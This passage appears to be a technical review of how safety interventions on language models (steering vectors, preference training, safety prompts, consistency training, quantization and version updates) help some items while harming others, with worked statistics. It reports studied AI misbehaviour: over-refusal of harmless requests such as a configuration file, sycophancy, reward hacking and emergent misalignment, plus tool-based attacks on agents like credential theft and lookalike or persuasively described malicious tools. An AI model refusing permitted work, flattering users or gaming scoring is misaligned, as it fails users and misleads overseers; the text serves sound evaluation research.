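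The steering vector is the average of the differences for a dataset's questions, so it is shorter when those differences point in conflicting directions and partly cancel. A typical question's difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector is the vector's length divided by that length. This gives an average similarity of about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least steerable.

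This also means that the link between agreement and effect size is partly automatic, because at a strength of 1, a dataset with high agreement gets a longer vector and so a stronger push. The link between agreement and fewer reversed items is more informative, because vector length is a poor explanation for it. For small pushes, a longer vector increases the size of every item's change without altering its sign.

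Braun overstates the finding about separability by concluding that it holds whichever line the activations are projected onto. d′ along the direction chosen by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating two groups, did not correlate significantly with d′ along the steering direction. The small overlap between the groups along such fitted directions is also weak evidence, because a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels. The evidence for separability along the steering vector itself is better. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the same measure to choose which layer to steer, and in Gemma-2-9B the layers with the highest d′ were at or near the best layer for most behaviours.

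Steering still moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way when Braun built vectors in seven ways, some of which added explicit instructions or five worked examples to the training prompts. Braun takes this as a sign that the model doesn't represent some behaviours as a single direction, in which case adding one fixed vector can't control them reliably. Braun also acknowledges that the evidence is correlational.

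### Could a negative slope be noise?

Random sampling can't explain these reversals, because the slopes are computed from the logits, which give the model's full next-token probabilities without sampling any answers. A rerun should give the same slope apart from tiny rounding differences. But even a very small negative slope counts as a reversal, so the share of reversed items should be reported with a histogram of the slopes.

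The steering vector is a more important source of variation, because a different set of training questions would have produced a slightly different vector. This effect was small in Braun's tests. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. The main experiments used 250 questions.

Changing the style of the training prompts mattered much more. Vectors for the same behaviour had similarities as low as 0.07, and questions that responded well to one vector often did not respond well to another. For some pairs of prompt styles, the correlation across questions was even negative. But the datasets that were easy to steer were largely the same for every style. A reversed item is therefore good evidence of what one vector does to one exact prompt, but weak evidence that the question itself is hard to steer.

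The share of reversed items also needs a null comparison. A vector unrelated to the behaviour should move about half of a balanced set of questions in each direction, so if 50% of the items in a dataset reverse, the vector has most likely failed to capture the behaviour at all. A dataset with 20% reversals and a strong average effect is more worrying in practice, because a developer who looked only at the average would probably use that vector.

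### Open-ended answers and newer models

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, tested whether reversal persists without answer letters. They used the same two models as Tan and colleagues and 13 of the same kind of multiple-choice datasets, then added two sets of open questions, one about truthfulness and one about safety. Each open question came with a good and a bad reference answer. The score was the log-probability of the whole good answer minus that of the whole bad one, and the slope was calculated as before. The table gives the share of items with a positive slope, first with one layer for all prompts and then with a small neural network choosing the layer for each prompt:

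| | Llama-2-7B, fixed layer | Llama-2-7B, layer per prompt | Qwen-1.5-14B, fixed layer | Qwen-1.5-14B, layer per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 75% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Open-ended, truthfulness | 64% | 65% | 62% | 67% |
| Open-ended, safety | 48% | 56% | 67% | 69% |

With a fixed layer, reversals were more common on the open questions than on the multiple-choice ones, which suggests that answer letters don't cause all of them. Llama's 48% on safety is what a useless vector would produce, and its average slope there was indistinguishable from zero. Qwen's vector, by contrast, had a strong average effect on safety but still moved about a third of the items the wrong way.

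This score adds up log-probabilities over every token, so longer answers affect it more. If a vector makes the model favour shorter answers, the score will fall wherever the good answer is the longer one, whether or not the model has become less safe. An evaluator could check for this by comparing reference answers of equal length. The score also measures only the probabilities the model assigns to two prepared answers, and the model's own answer may differ from both.

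Gadgil and colleagues repeated the tests on Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model. As before, choosing the layer separately for each prompt raised the share of items with a positive slope, on both multiple-choice and open questions. The share with a fixed layer must therefore have been below 100%, so reversal isn't confined to the older models.

Studies that judge the model's own text have found uneven effects too, although the available figures are averages. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports these scores for how strongly answers showed each behaviour:

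| | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy scores changed as intended. A line fitted to the refusal scores would slope upward, but adding the vector left refusal slightly below its unsteered level. The line for hallucination would be flat, even though steering in either direction raised the score. The slope alone can miss both patterns, so an evaluator should also compare each steered score with the unsteered one. The hallucination result may be partly due to judge error. *Sweep Less, Steer More* warns that strong steering often produces degenerate text, which a judge can mistake for hallucination.

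Noise becomes a serious problem once the evaluator has to sample text. Suppose steering from −1.5 to 1.5 raises an item's probability of showing a behaviour from 42.5% to 57.5%. The true slope is 0.05 per unit, but an estimate from ten answers at each of the seven strengths has a standard error of about 0.06. Around 20% of such items would appear reversed by chance, even though steering worked on all of them. A count of reversed items in judged text therefore needs the same checks against noise as a count of new failures.

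*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) gives the best evidence that reversal can be systematic. Torop and colleagues steered individual attention heads, which are small components within a layer, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. Some vectors were very good at detecting a concept in a text, but adding them made the model show *less* of it on average. One Qwen vector for wealth-seeking ranked a text with the concept above one without it 97% of the time, yet had a strong reversed effect. The team selected 45 such vectors using one set of questions, and many remained strongly reversed on a separate test set, so those reversals weren't just due to chance.

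Good separability doesn't guarantee that a vector pushes in the right direction, at least for single attention heads. Torop and colleagues found that vectors that push the wrong way make later heads respond as if the concept were absent, and used that response to decide which vectors to flip. In 27 of 30 experiments, flipping them improved the judged results of a method that steers many heads at once. This works because the flipped vectors had the wrong effect on average. If a vector's average effect is right, flipping it would fix the minority of items that move the wrong way but make the rest worse. Choosing the layer for each prompt is more promising in that case, but about 15% of the multiple-choice items in Gadgil and colleagues' tests still had no positive slope.

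## Where do safety training and safety prompts help, and where do they do harm?

Like steering, training on human preferences improves some answers and makes others worse. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens by comparing a model's answers to the same prompts before and after training.

They studied two widely used methods. In *PPO* (proximal policy optimization), the model writes an answer to each prompt, a separate *reward model* trained on human preferences scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *DPO* (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of existing answers and raises the probability of the one people preferred relative to the other, without a reward model.

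Open-ended answers aren't simply right or wrong, so Zhu and colleagues define a negative flip, their equivalent of a new failure, by comparing scores. Under PPO, prompt x is a negative flip if

R(x, old model's answer) − R(x, new model's answer) > ε

where R is the reward model's score and ε is a small margin. DPO doesn't have the new model write answers during training, so the definition uses the answer y that people preferred:

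log p<sub>old</sub>(y | x) − log p<sub>new</sub>(y | x) > ε

This condition detects a fall in the probability of one particular good answer, but the new model might still write a different answer that is just as good.

These definitions guide the training. To evaluate the finished models, Zhu and colleagues had judges compare the old and new answers directly. A prompt counted as a negative flip if the old answer was better and as a win if the new one was. With GPT-4 Turbo judging about 100 prompts from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO produced 24.1% negative flips and 56.0% wins. Llama 3 70B judged more prompts, about 1,000 from each of the first two datasets below and 600 from CVALUES, a Chinese set of questions about values and responsibility:

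| | Negative flips | Wins | Negative flips with FlipGuard | Wins with FlipGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 19.4% | 57.2% | 19.0% | 56.7% |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 33.5% | 46.6% | 28.8% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback, PPO | 25.8% | 32.1% | 22.5% | 37.1% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 24.1% | 37.6% | 20.6% | 43.8% |
| CVALUES, PPO | 24.6% | 55.7% | 18.7% | 59.6% |
| CVALUES, DPO | 53.2% | 27.4% | 31.3% | 50.8% |

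The old answer can be better even when both are safe, so a negative flip in this table isn't necessarily a new failure. For HH-RLHF, the instructions for the language-model judges listed qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and detail, but didn't mention safety. The choice of judge can also change whether training appears to help. For DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Llama 3's judgments gave more wins than negative flips, but a reward model's scores gave 55.9% negative flips and 39.9% wins.

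### How many flips would an unchanged model produce?

To reduce noise in the judging, Zhu and colleagues ignored reward differences smaller than 0.1 and counted a language model's verdict as a negative flip only if two runs of the judge agreed. But they did not measure how many negative flips appear when the model is unchanged. If an unchanged model answers a prompt twice, one answer will often be better than the other. In half of those cases the first will be better, which can look like a negative flip.

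Random variation between answers could account for all the negative flips in the GPT-4 Turbo result. Suppose the difference in quality between the new answer and the old one follows the same bell curve on every prompt, and the judge calls a tie when the difference is small. Rates of 24.1% negative flips and 56.0% wins then fit an average improvement of 0.43 standard deviations on every prompt. Under these assumptions, PPO made the answers to no prompt worse on average, and it produced fewer negative flips than an unchanged model, which would have 39% negative flips and 39% wins.

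The same two rates could also come from a model that really got worse on a quarter of the prompts. Sampling several answers per prompt from each version would distinguish these cases. The gap between wins and negative flips is more reliable than either rate, because noise adds to both equally. By these judges' standards, the gap shows that PPO on HH-RLHF improved the average answer and that DPO on CVALUES made it worse.

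### Training against negative flips

*FlipGuard* is also the name of a method for reducing negative flips. It adds a term to the training loss that applies only to examples that meet the conditions above:

loss = usual loss − γ × F × log p<sub>new</sub>(y | x)

F is 1 for a negative flip and 0 otherwise. Under PPO, y is the old model's better answer, so the extra term pulls the new model back toward that answer. Under DPO, y is the answer people preferred. Ordinary DPO can lower that answer's probability as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further, and the extra term counteracts this. The weight γ is usually 0.005 or 0.01.

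FlipGuard lowered the rate of negative flips in all 22 comparisons across four datasets, two training methods and up to three judges. Wins mostly rose, whereas they would tend to fall if FlipGuard were just changing the model less. Zhu and colleagues also tested a simpler version that applies the extra term to every example, not only to negative flips. FlipGuard had fewer negative flips than this version in 20 of the 22 comparisons. Noise should affect models trained with and without FlipGuard about equally, so these comparisons are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

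The size of the benefit is less certain. With PPO on HH-RLHF, the reduction by Llama 3's count was about 4 prompts in 1,000. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback tests with three other base models, the rate fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by less than 2 points in 10 of them. Another training run could easily change differences that small. The largest improvement in the table, for DPO on CVALUES, is a special case because DPO had badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions there, and Zhu and colleagues raised γ to 1 to repair it.

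Training can also do damage that a preference test doesn't measure. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 39.9% to 5.5%. Its average over six general benchmarks fell by only 1.9 points, because it did much better on two of the others. With FlipGuard, maths accuracy was 24.7%, still well below its level before training.

### One safety prompt, opposite effects

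A safety prompt can reduce one kind of attack and increase another. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. Each task contained one of 20 types of attack. The researchers then put a safety prompt before the user's request, with instructions for the model to refuse malicious requests and to stop if it came across destructive commands, attempts to obtain passwords or suspicious tool calls.

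Overall, attacks succeeded 39.88% of the time without the prompt and 38.65% with it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.29). The results for five types of attack were much larger:

| Type of attack | Tasks | Success without prompt | Success with prompt | Change in successes, all 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code execution | 10 | 26.2% | 4.6% | −28 |
| Credential theft | 9 | 41.9% | 20.5% | −25 |
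| Remote access control | 10 | 13.1% | 2.3% | −14 |
| Preference manipulation | 22 | 47.6% | 54.9% | +21 |
| Function overlapping | 23 | 50.2% | 59.5% | +28 |
| All 20 types | 245 | 39.9% | 38.7% | −39 |

(The counts and some of the rates follow from the published percentages.)

Zong and colleagues report the changes as −21.54% for malicious code execution and +9.36% for function overlapping, both in percentage points. The prompt cut successful malicious code attacks by 82%, from 34 to 6, and increased successful function-overlapping attacks by 19%, from 150 to 178. Each change is 28 attacks, so the two cancel in the overall count.

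The three attack types that became less successful all start with user input that asks for something like running harmful code or revealing a password, which the safety prompt explicitly warns about. In function overlapping, the attacker offers a tool whose name resembles that of a trusted one, and in preference manipulation, the attacker describes a tool persuasively so that the model will choose it. Neither tool has to look dangerous, which may explain why the prompt didn't help against these two attacks, but not why they succeeded more often.

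The evidence is stronger for the reductions than for the increases. After Holm's correction for 20 types of attack, the fall for malicious code execution (p = 0.0016) would remain significant, and the fall for credential theft (p = 0.0027) would narrowly miss significance. Zong and colleagues report the two increases only as p < 0.05. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the larger one, for function overlapping, since it would typically change the count by about 12 at most if the results were independent. But there were only 23 tasks of this type, and another 23 might have given a different result. The largest increase of all, 23.1 points for misuse of excessive privileges, appears to come from three more models failing a single task.

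These results are category totals, but we can sometimes infer a lot about the items from them. Only 6 malicious code attacks succeeded with the prompt, so there were at most 6 new failures and at least 28 fixes. For function overlapping, the number of new failures could be anywhere from 28 to 149. To narrow that range, Zong and colleagues would need to publish each item's results with and without the prompt.

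The prompt's effect also varied by model. Attack success fell by 9.0 points (22 fewer successful attacks) for OpenAI's o4-mini and rose by 5.3 points (13 more) for Kimi K2. Seven of the nine proprietary models improved, while all four open ones got worse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the prompt reduced attack success on 4 of the 20 types, but the overall rate didn't change.

*Beacon* (Pandey, Puniya and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case with prompts meant to reduce sycophancy. Models had to choose the better of two answers, one well reasoned and one flattering, to each of 75 questions. Each model then got a prompt written to counter its most common mistakes. Gemma 2 27B chose correctly on 70 questions without its prompt and on 46 with it. The prompt could have fixed at most 5 errors, so it must have caused between 24 and 29 new ones. Some of these may have been answers in the wrong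 format, which the test counts as errors. Mixtral got one more question right with its prompt than without it.

GPT-4o got 70 questions right both with and without the prompt. Its five errors fell into slightly different categories with the prompt, so it may have corrected one answer and got a different question wrong. Pandey and colleagues report the types of error as shares of the total, so we can't tell whether the same five questions were wrong both times.

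### Gains confined to part of the data

An improvement can also be real but narrow. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related inputs, mostly by training it on its own answers. They fine-tuned models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven forms of consistency training.

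One safety training method trains the model to have the same internal activations whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue. It lowered reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by an average of 55.2 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 18.8 points. Africa and Mani used separate models for each kind of misbehaviour, so these changes did not occur together in one model, but they are evidence that the same method can help with one problem and worsen another.

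Reward hacking (76%) and sycophancy (78%) were about equally common before consistency training, so their frequency doesn't explain the difference. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces behaviour that is already consistent. Sycophantic answers tended to follow a fixed form of praise and agreement, while reward hacks varied widely. But the pattern doesn't hold at every scale. In ten runs with 70-billion-parameter models, the methods that train on a model's own answers always increased reward hacking, by 23.0 points on average.

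Africa and Mani also looked at which bad answers disappeared. They did this for *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A judge scored each answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 100 (totally aligned), and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. They then tried other cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Change in share of answers below it |
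|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 points |
| 30 | −4.3 points |
| 40 | −6.7 points |

By subtraction, 5.1 points of the 6.7-point fall came from answers that scored between 20 and 39. Africa and Mani conclude that consistency training disproportionately removes borderline answers and leaves the worst ones relatively untouched. These figures alone don't show that the removal was disproportionate, because the published analysis gives the changes but not the starting share at each cut-off. If borderline answers were about three times as common as severe ones to begin with, both groups shrank by roughly the same proportion. Still, most of the answers that disappeared were borderline, so a developer who saw only the 6.7-point fall might think training had removed more severe misbehaviour than it did.

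This evidence pools answers from all questions, so it doesn't show which questions improved or whether any got worse. The data could probably show both. The analysis covers 509,453 answers from 95 evaluations of 56 questions, or nearly 100 answers per question in each evaluation if they are evenly spread. Most of the examples so far have only ten answers per item, while nearly 100 is enough to draw a scatter plot with narrow noise bands.

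In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found gains only in certain categories when they trained models to *abstain*, or decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They first estimated how much each training example affected abstention on 300 target questions, most of which either had no known answer or rested on a false premise. They then took the 2.5% of examples that seemed to matter most and replaced the responses with abstentions.

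The models abstained more on both kinds of target question, but the gains were much smaller on questions that were subjective or lacked necessary context. When Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen examples instead, the gains were spread more evenly. They take the narrow gains as a good sign, because a model that had simply learned to refuse more would have abstained more on everything. The narrow gains are a drawback, however, if the goal is better abstention in general.

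The overall gain from a safety method that targets certain kinds of question depends heavily on the mix of questions in the test. If abstention rose by 20 points on targeted questions and by 2 points on the rest, the overall gain would be 16.4 points on a test with 80% targeted questions and 5.6 points on a test with 20%. Reporting each category separately solves this problem, but it doesn't show which questions changed.

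### Why harmful prompts need harmless counterparts

A benchmark made up only of harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, with many fixes and no new failures. Zhu and colleagues give an example of over-refusal after DPO, a form of preference training. A user asked for a configuration file for Mosquitto, a program that passes messages between household devices and other machines. The original model wrote one, but after DPO the model apologised and said it could not provide configuration files directly.

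Each harmful prompt in the test needs a harmless counterpart with similar wording, length and style. For example, a question about how to kill a person could be paired with one about how to kill a frozen computer program. Adding a few ordinary questions isn't enough, because a model can become much more cautious and still answer requests for recipes. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama, for instance, refused more harmless lookalikes, but its refusals of ordinary requests hardly increased.

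With matched prompts, an evaluator can ask whether the model has become better at recognising harm or has just lowered its threshold for refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request seems dangerous enough, and the perceived danger of harmful and harmless requests follows two bell curves of equal width. Before the intervention, the model refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

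d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.49

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Now suppose the intervention lowers only the threshold, and the model refuses 90% of harmful requests. With d′ unchanged, refusals of harmless requests would rise from 5% to 11.4%. If they stayed at 5%, d′ would rise to 2.93, and the model would have become better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

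The harm benchmark score would improve by 10 points either way. The difference for users could be large, since most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 100 were harmful and the rest resembled the harmless half of the test, lowering the threshold would stop 10 more harmful answers in every 10,000 requests and cause about 630 more unnecessary refusals. The real number of unnecessary refusals would be much lower, because most harmless requests look nothing like harmful ones. How many are worth accepting depends on how dangerous the 10 answers would have been.

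Evaluators can also analyse the matched prompts as pairs. For each pair, they subtract the change in refusals of the harmless prompt from the change in refusals of the harmful one, then average the differences. This gives a more precise estimate when both prompts in a pair respond similarly to the intervention. But a positive average doesn't prove that the model's judgement improved. The average would be 10 − 6.4 = 3.6 points in the example where only the threshold moved, so evaluators should also calculate d′ or a similar measure. The individual pairs are also worth reading, especially those where the model began refusing both prompts.

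A lower score on a test of harmless prompts can be hard to interpret without the individual answers. Luo and colleagues applied their rewriting method to safety refusals in OLMo2-7B, a small open model. In the version that most improved refusals, the score on one set of harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 0.792 to 0.880, but the score on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model had started refusing too much.

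More refusal is a plausible explanation, but two other results in the same experiment don't fit it. The score on a second set of benign prompts rose from 0.644 to 0.764, when it should have fallen too. And when Luo and colleagues trained the model *against* refusing, the XSTest score fell to 0.252 again, when it should have risen. Either training in both directions damaged the answers in some other way, or the scores don't measure over-refusal as cleanly as they appear to. Labelling each answer as a refusal, a useful reply or something else would help show which.

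The effect of Zong and colleagues' safety prompt on harmless tasks is unknown for a similar reason. They judged the prompt by attack success, and a model that stops at the first sign of trouble does well on that measure even if it never finishes the user's task. In a separate experiment, they rewrote the descriptions of harmless tools to sound dangerous, and all four models still used the tools. Repeating that experiment with the safety prompt in place would show whether the prompt makes models refuse harmless tools.

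## Do changes on single items matter if the average holds?

A safety method can leave the average almost unchanged and still cause unsafe answers to prompts that used to get safe ones. Some researchers treat every new failure as a harm in itself, because people come to rely on behaviour that worked. Others regard most label changes on single prompts as noise and base their conclusions on the average. Most of the evidence for the first view comes from tests of accuracy, not safety.

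### Fewer errors, but in new places

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate system can make its users do worse. Paid online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and sound ones, helped by an AI that was right 80% of the time. Accepting the AI's recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while checking the object by hand earned nothing. The AI's errors followed a simple pattern, such as getting every blue square wrong, so workers could learn when to distrust it. Halfway through, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Workers did better if the update caused no new errors, but if it put errors in new places, they did worse than if the AI had stayed at 80%.

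A worker who knows the original pattern accepts only the 80 right recommendations in every 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose the update moves all the errors to objects the worker has learned to trust. Out of habit, the worker now accepts 65 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones, and earns $0.20. The worker would earn $3.40 after learning the new pattern, so the harm lasts only until then.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the *negative flip rate*, the number of new failures divided by the number of test items. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both got 78.3% of images right, but their results differed on 10.4% of images, so replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5.2% of images without improving average accuracy.

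Many of these new failures are avoidable. Yan and colleagues trained the new model to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. For a smaller network trained twice, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues averaged the old and new models' weights, which reduced negative flips in text classifiers by up to a factor of three (*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, 2023). They argue that users notice immediately when a familiar request stops working, but notice better overall accuracy only over time.

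The argument from reliance applies only partly to safety. It applies fully to over-refusal, because a nurse loses something that worked when the model starts refusing her routine questions about doses. People who want help with a crime have no claim to consistency. But companies that build products on a model often add filters for its known weaknesses, and a new failure may occur where they have no filter.

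### Flip rates in language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to language models. It calls a new failure on one item *instance regression*, and all such failures together *model update regression*. It also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

Echterhoff and colleagues report negative flip rates above 60% for some model updates. Rates this high appear to come from a dialogue summarization test, which counts any fall in a summary's word overlap with a reference as a negative flip. Two equally good models that word their summaries differently would have a negative flip rate of about 50% on this test. The update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 had a rate of 49.0%, with hardly any change in the average score. On multiple-choice and maths questions, where an answer is right or wrong, the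 rates ran from 2.0% to 11.6%. The researchers also report the average size of the falls, which is more informative for summaries than the number of falls.

Their remedy is to train a small set of extra weights to match the new model wherever its next token is right and the old model wherever the new one is wrong. The largest reduction in negative flips was about 40%, from 10.3% to 6.1%, for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations. But accuracy also rose by 6.6 points, which tends to reduce negative flips by itself. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. This ratio fell from 52% to 41%, so roughly half of the improvement reflects better accuracy and half closer agreement with the old model. FlipGuard later applied a similar idea to preference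 training.

Many answers can also change when nobody is trying to improve the model. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared language models with compressed copies on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

Gains and losses can balance because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap between the model's top two options, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of right answers changed on one benchmark, compared with 13.2% of wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer should become right a little more than a third of the time, so about 5% of all wrong answers should become right. At these rates, gains and losses balance if the model gets half the questions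 right, and a model that gets more right should lose a little accuracy.

Dutta and colleagues also tried to show that these changes matter to users by having GPT-4 score 80 two-part conversations. The original Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. This is suggestive, but all six comparisons use the same baseline score, which may have been high by chance. One compressed copy of the 13B model scored 0.35 higher than its original, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's scoring. They describe flips as only a warning, because flips may or may not lead to visibly worse answers.

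### The case for the average

Many labels can change while the unsafe rate stays the same. Kaya therefore leads with the net change and gives this churn only as context, whereas Cacioli wants developers to report churn alongside accuracy.

Counting only the items that the old model got right makes the noise harder to see. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a study of compressing a model's working memory, measures safety mainly by the share of previously refused prompts that the compressed model complies with. This is meant to keep prompts that the model never refused from diluting the result. But selecting prompts by their first result invites regression to the mean, so even an unchanged model that sampled its answers would comply with some of them on a second run. The measure omits prompts that changed from compliance to refusal, which would reveal this noise.

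Kadadekar takes a middle position and recommends reporting rare changes in one direction separately from the average. One of Kadadekar's experiments tested whether other people's requests processed in the same batch affect a model's refusals. It found no average effect, though it could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 points or more. However, 28 of the 31 labels that changed did so toward unsafe. These results don't conflict, because a split of 28 to 3 changes the average by well under one point, too little for the test to detect reliably. The same few prompts may have changed in several conditions, so the 31 changes are probably not independent.

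### Is the item a sample, and did its failure probability move?

Much of the disagreement comes from using tests for different purposes. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the exact questions in a test) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider set of similar questions). If the prompts are a sample, each one matters only as evidence about requests outside the test.ּSwapping a failure on one prompt for an equally serious failure on another then leaves the estimated risk unchanged, and the average is the right main result to report. If the prompts are a fixed list of cases that the model must handle, such as attacks that have already caused damage, success on one doesn't make up for failure on another.

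It also matters whether the item's failure probability rose or only its label changed. A label change alone is noise on a sampled prompt, but on a must-pass prompt it means that the old version was failing some of the time too. The old version therefore didn't meet the requirement either, and going back to it would not help.

The original model's confidence is an easy-to-get hint about which kind of change has occurred. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that in one model, questions where the top answer had a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3% of the test but contained 86% of the flips in one 4-bit copy and 90% in another. One of those copies flipped only 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident, so a flip on such a question is worth examining more closely.

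### Can anyone predict which answers an update will break?

Version updates are harder to anticipate than quantization. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates in the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, between models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They treated a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. Each version answered six benchmarks of multiple-choice, maths and programming questions once, at temperature zero. These are some of the results:

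| Benchmark and update | Right before | Of these, wrong after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3 to 3.1 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) | −0.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) | +2.1 points |
| GSM8K maths, Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) | +3.1 points |
| MATH, Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 449 | 248 (55.2%) | +1.8 points |
| MBPP programming, Llama 3 to 3.1 | 257 | 26 (10.1%) | +2.2 points |

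Sheng and Lu divide by the answers that the old model got right, whereas Yan and colleagues divide by all items. The rate in the first row is 9.2% by Yan and colleagues' definition, which is within the range that Echterhoff and colleagues found. Llama 3.1 ended up only 0.6 points lower on that test, so it must also have gained about 260 right answers. Some of these flips are probably near-ties, since about a quarter of the flipped labels in Cacioli's study of the same update reflected no reliable change.

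The researchers then looked for signals that could flag broken answers without an answer key. Some signals came from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compared the two versions, such as *likelihood drift*, the difference between the probabilities they assign to the same text. The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it ranked a random broken answer as riskier than a random preserved one, so guessing would score 0.5.

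On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85, and comparing the versions' internal states added little. On the harder maths test, likelihood drift improved on confidence by 0.06 to 0.08 for three of the five updates and made almost no difference for the other two. On HumanEval, a programming test, likelihood drift helped greatly for Gemma and hurt for Mistral, but each update had only 10 to 17 broken answers. The old model's confidence was fairly predictive on MMLU-Pro, at 0.74 to 0.84, but close to guessing on much of the programming, so updates can break answers that the old model gave confidently.

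Even the good scores depend on knowing which questions the old model answered correctly. Without that information, the score for the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one of three trials, on 164 programming problems, this repaired 29% of the broken answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems, but the researchers chose the signal after seeing the results. In the other two trials, sending questions back brought no clear net gain because the old model also got some of them wrong. None of these experiments tested safety. For now, a developer has to run the safety prompts to find out which ones an update breaks.

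### Weighing gains against losses

One way to combine fixes and new failures of different importance is to give each item a severity weight w<sub>i</sub> and add up the weighted paired differences:

weighted change = Σ w<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

A negative total is an improvement. Each item's weight depends on what the prompt asks for, so fixes and new failures are weighted the same way and noise still cancels on average.

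Weighting new failures more heavily *because they are new* is riskier. Bansal and colleagues do this in training, with an adjustable extra penalty for errors that the old model did not make. In an evaluation with one answer per prompt, such a penalty would also apply to noise. Suppose each new failure counts as 1.5 fixes. Case B, where 20 prompts went from always safe to always unsafe, has 30 fixes and 20 new failures, so it scores the same as no change. Case C, where every prompt became slightly safer, has 34 fixes and 24 apparent new failures, so it scores worse than no change. An evaluator who wants such a penalty should apply it to estimated failure probabilities, not to single labels.

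Developers can also set a limit for each category, so that better results on insults can't offset worse results on weapons. A limit on each type of attack would have drawn attention to the extra function-overlapping attacks that succeeded with Zong and colleagues' safety prompt. But checking these limits takes a lot of data. With 5% churn and no true change, about 770 prompts give an 80% chance of showing that a category has not become more than 2 points worse. For a 5-point limit, it takes about 120.

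The strictest rule for named cases is that every one must pass. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for product teams, recommends separate *regression* tests for tasks that an agent already handles, with a pass rate of nearly 100%. It also describes a measure that counts a task as passed only if every repeated attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes all three of three attempts only 42% of the time.

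Such a rule needs a stated number of attempts per prompt. Ten safe answers out of ten are compatible with a failure probability as high as 26%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 safe answers without a failure. On a long list, even a model that rarely fails is likely to give at least one unsafe answer. A model with a 0.1% failure probability on each of 100 named prompts has only a 37% chance of giving 1,000 safe answers in ten rounds. Some prompts that joined the list after a single safe answer will also fail later because of regression to the mean.

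### Eleven fixes and one severe failure

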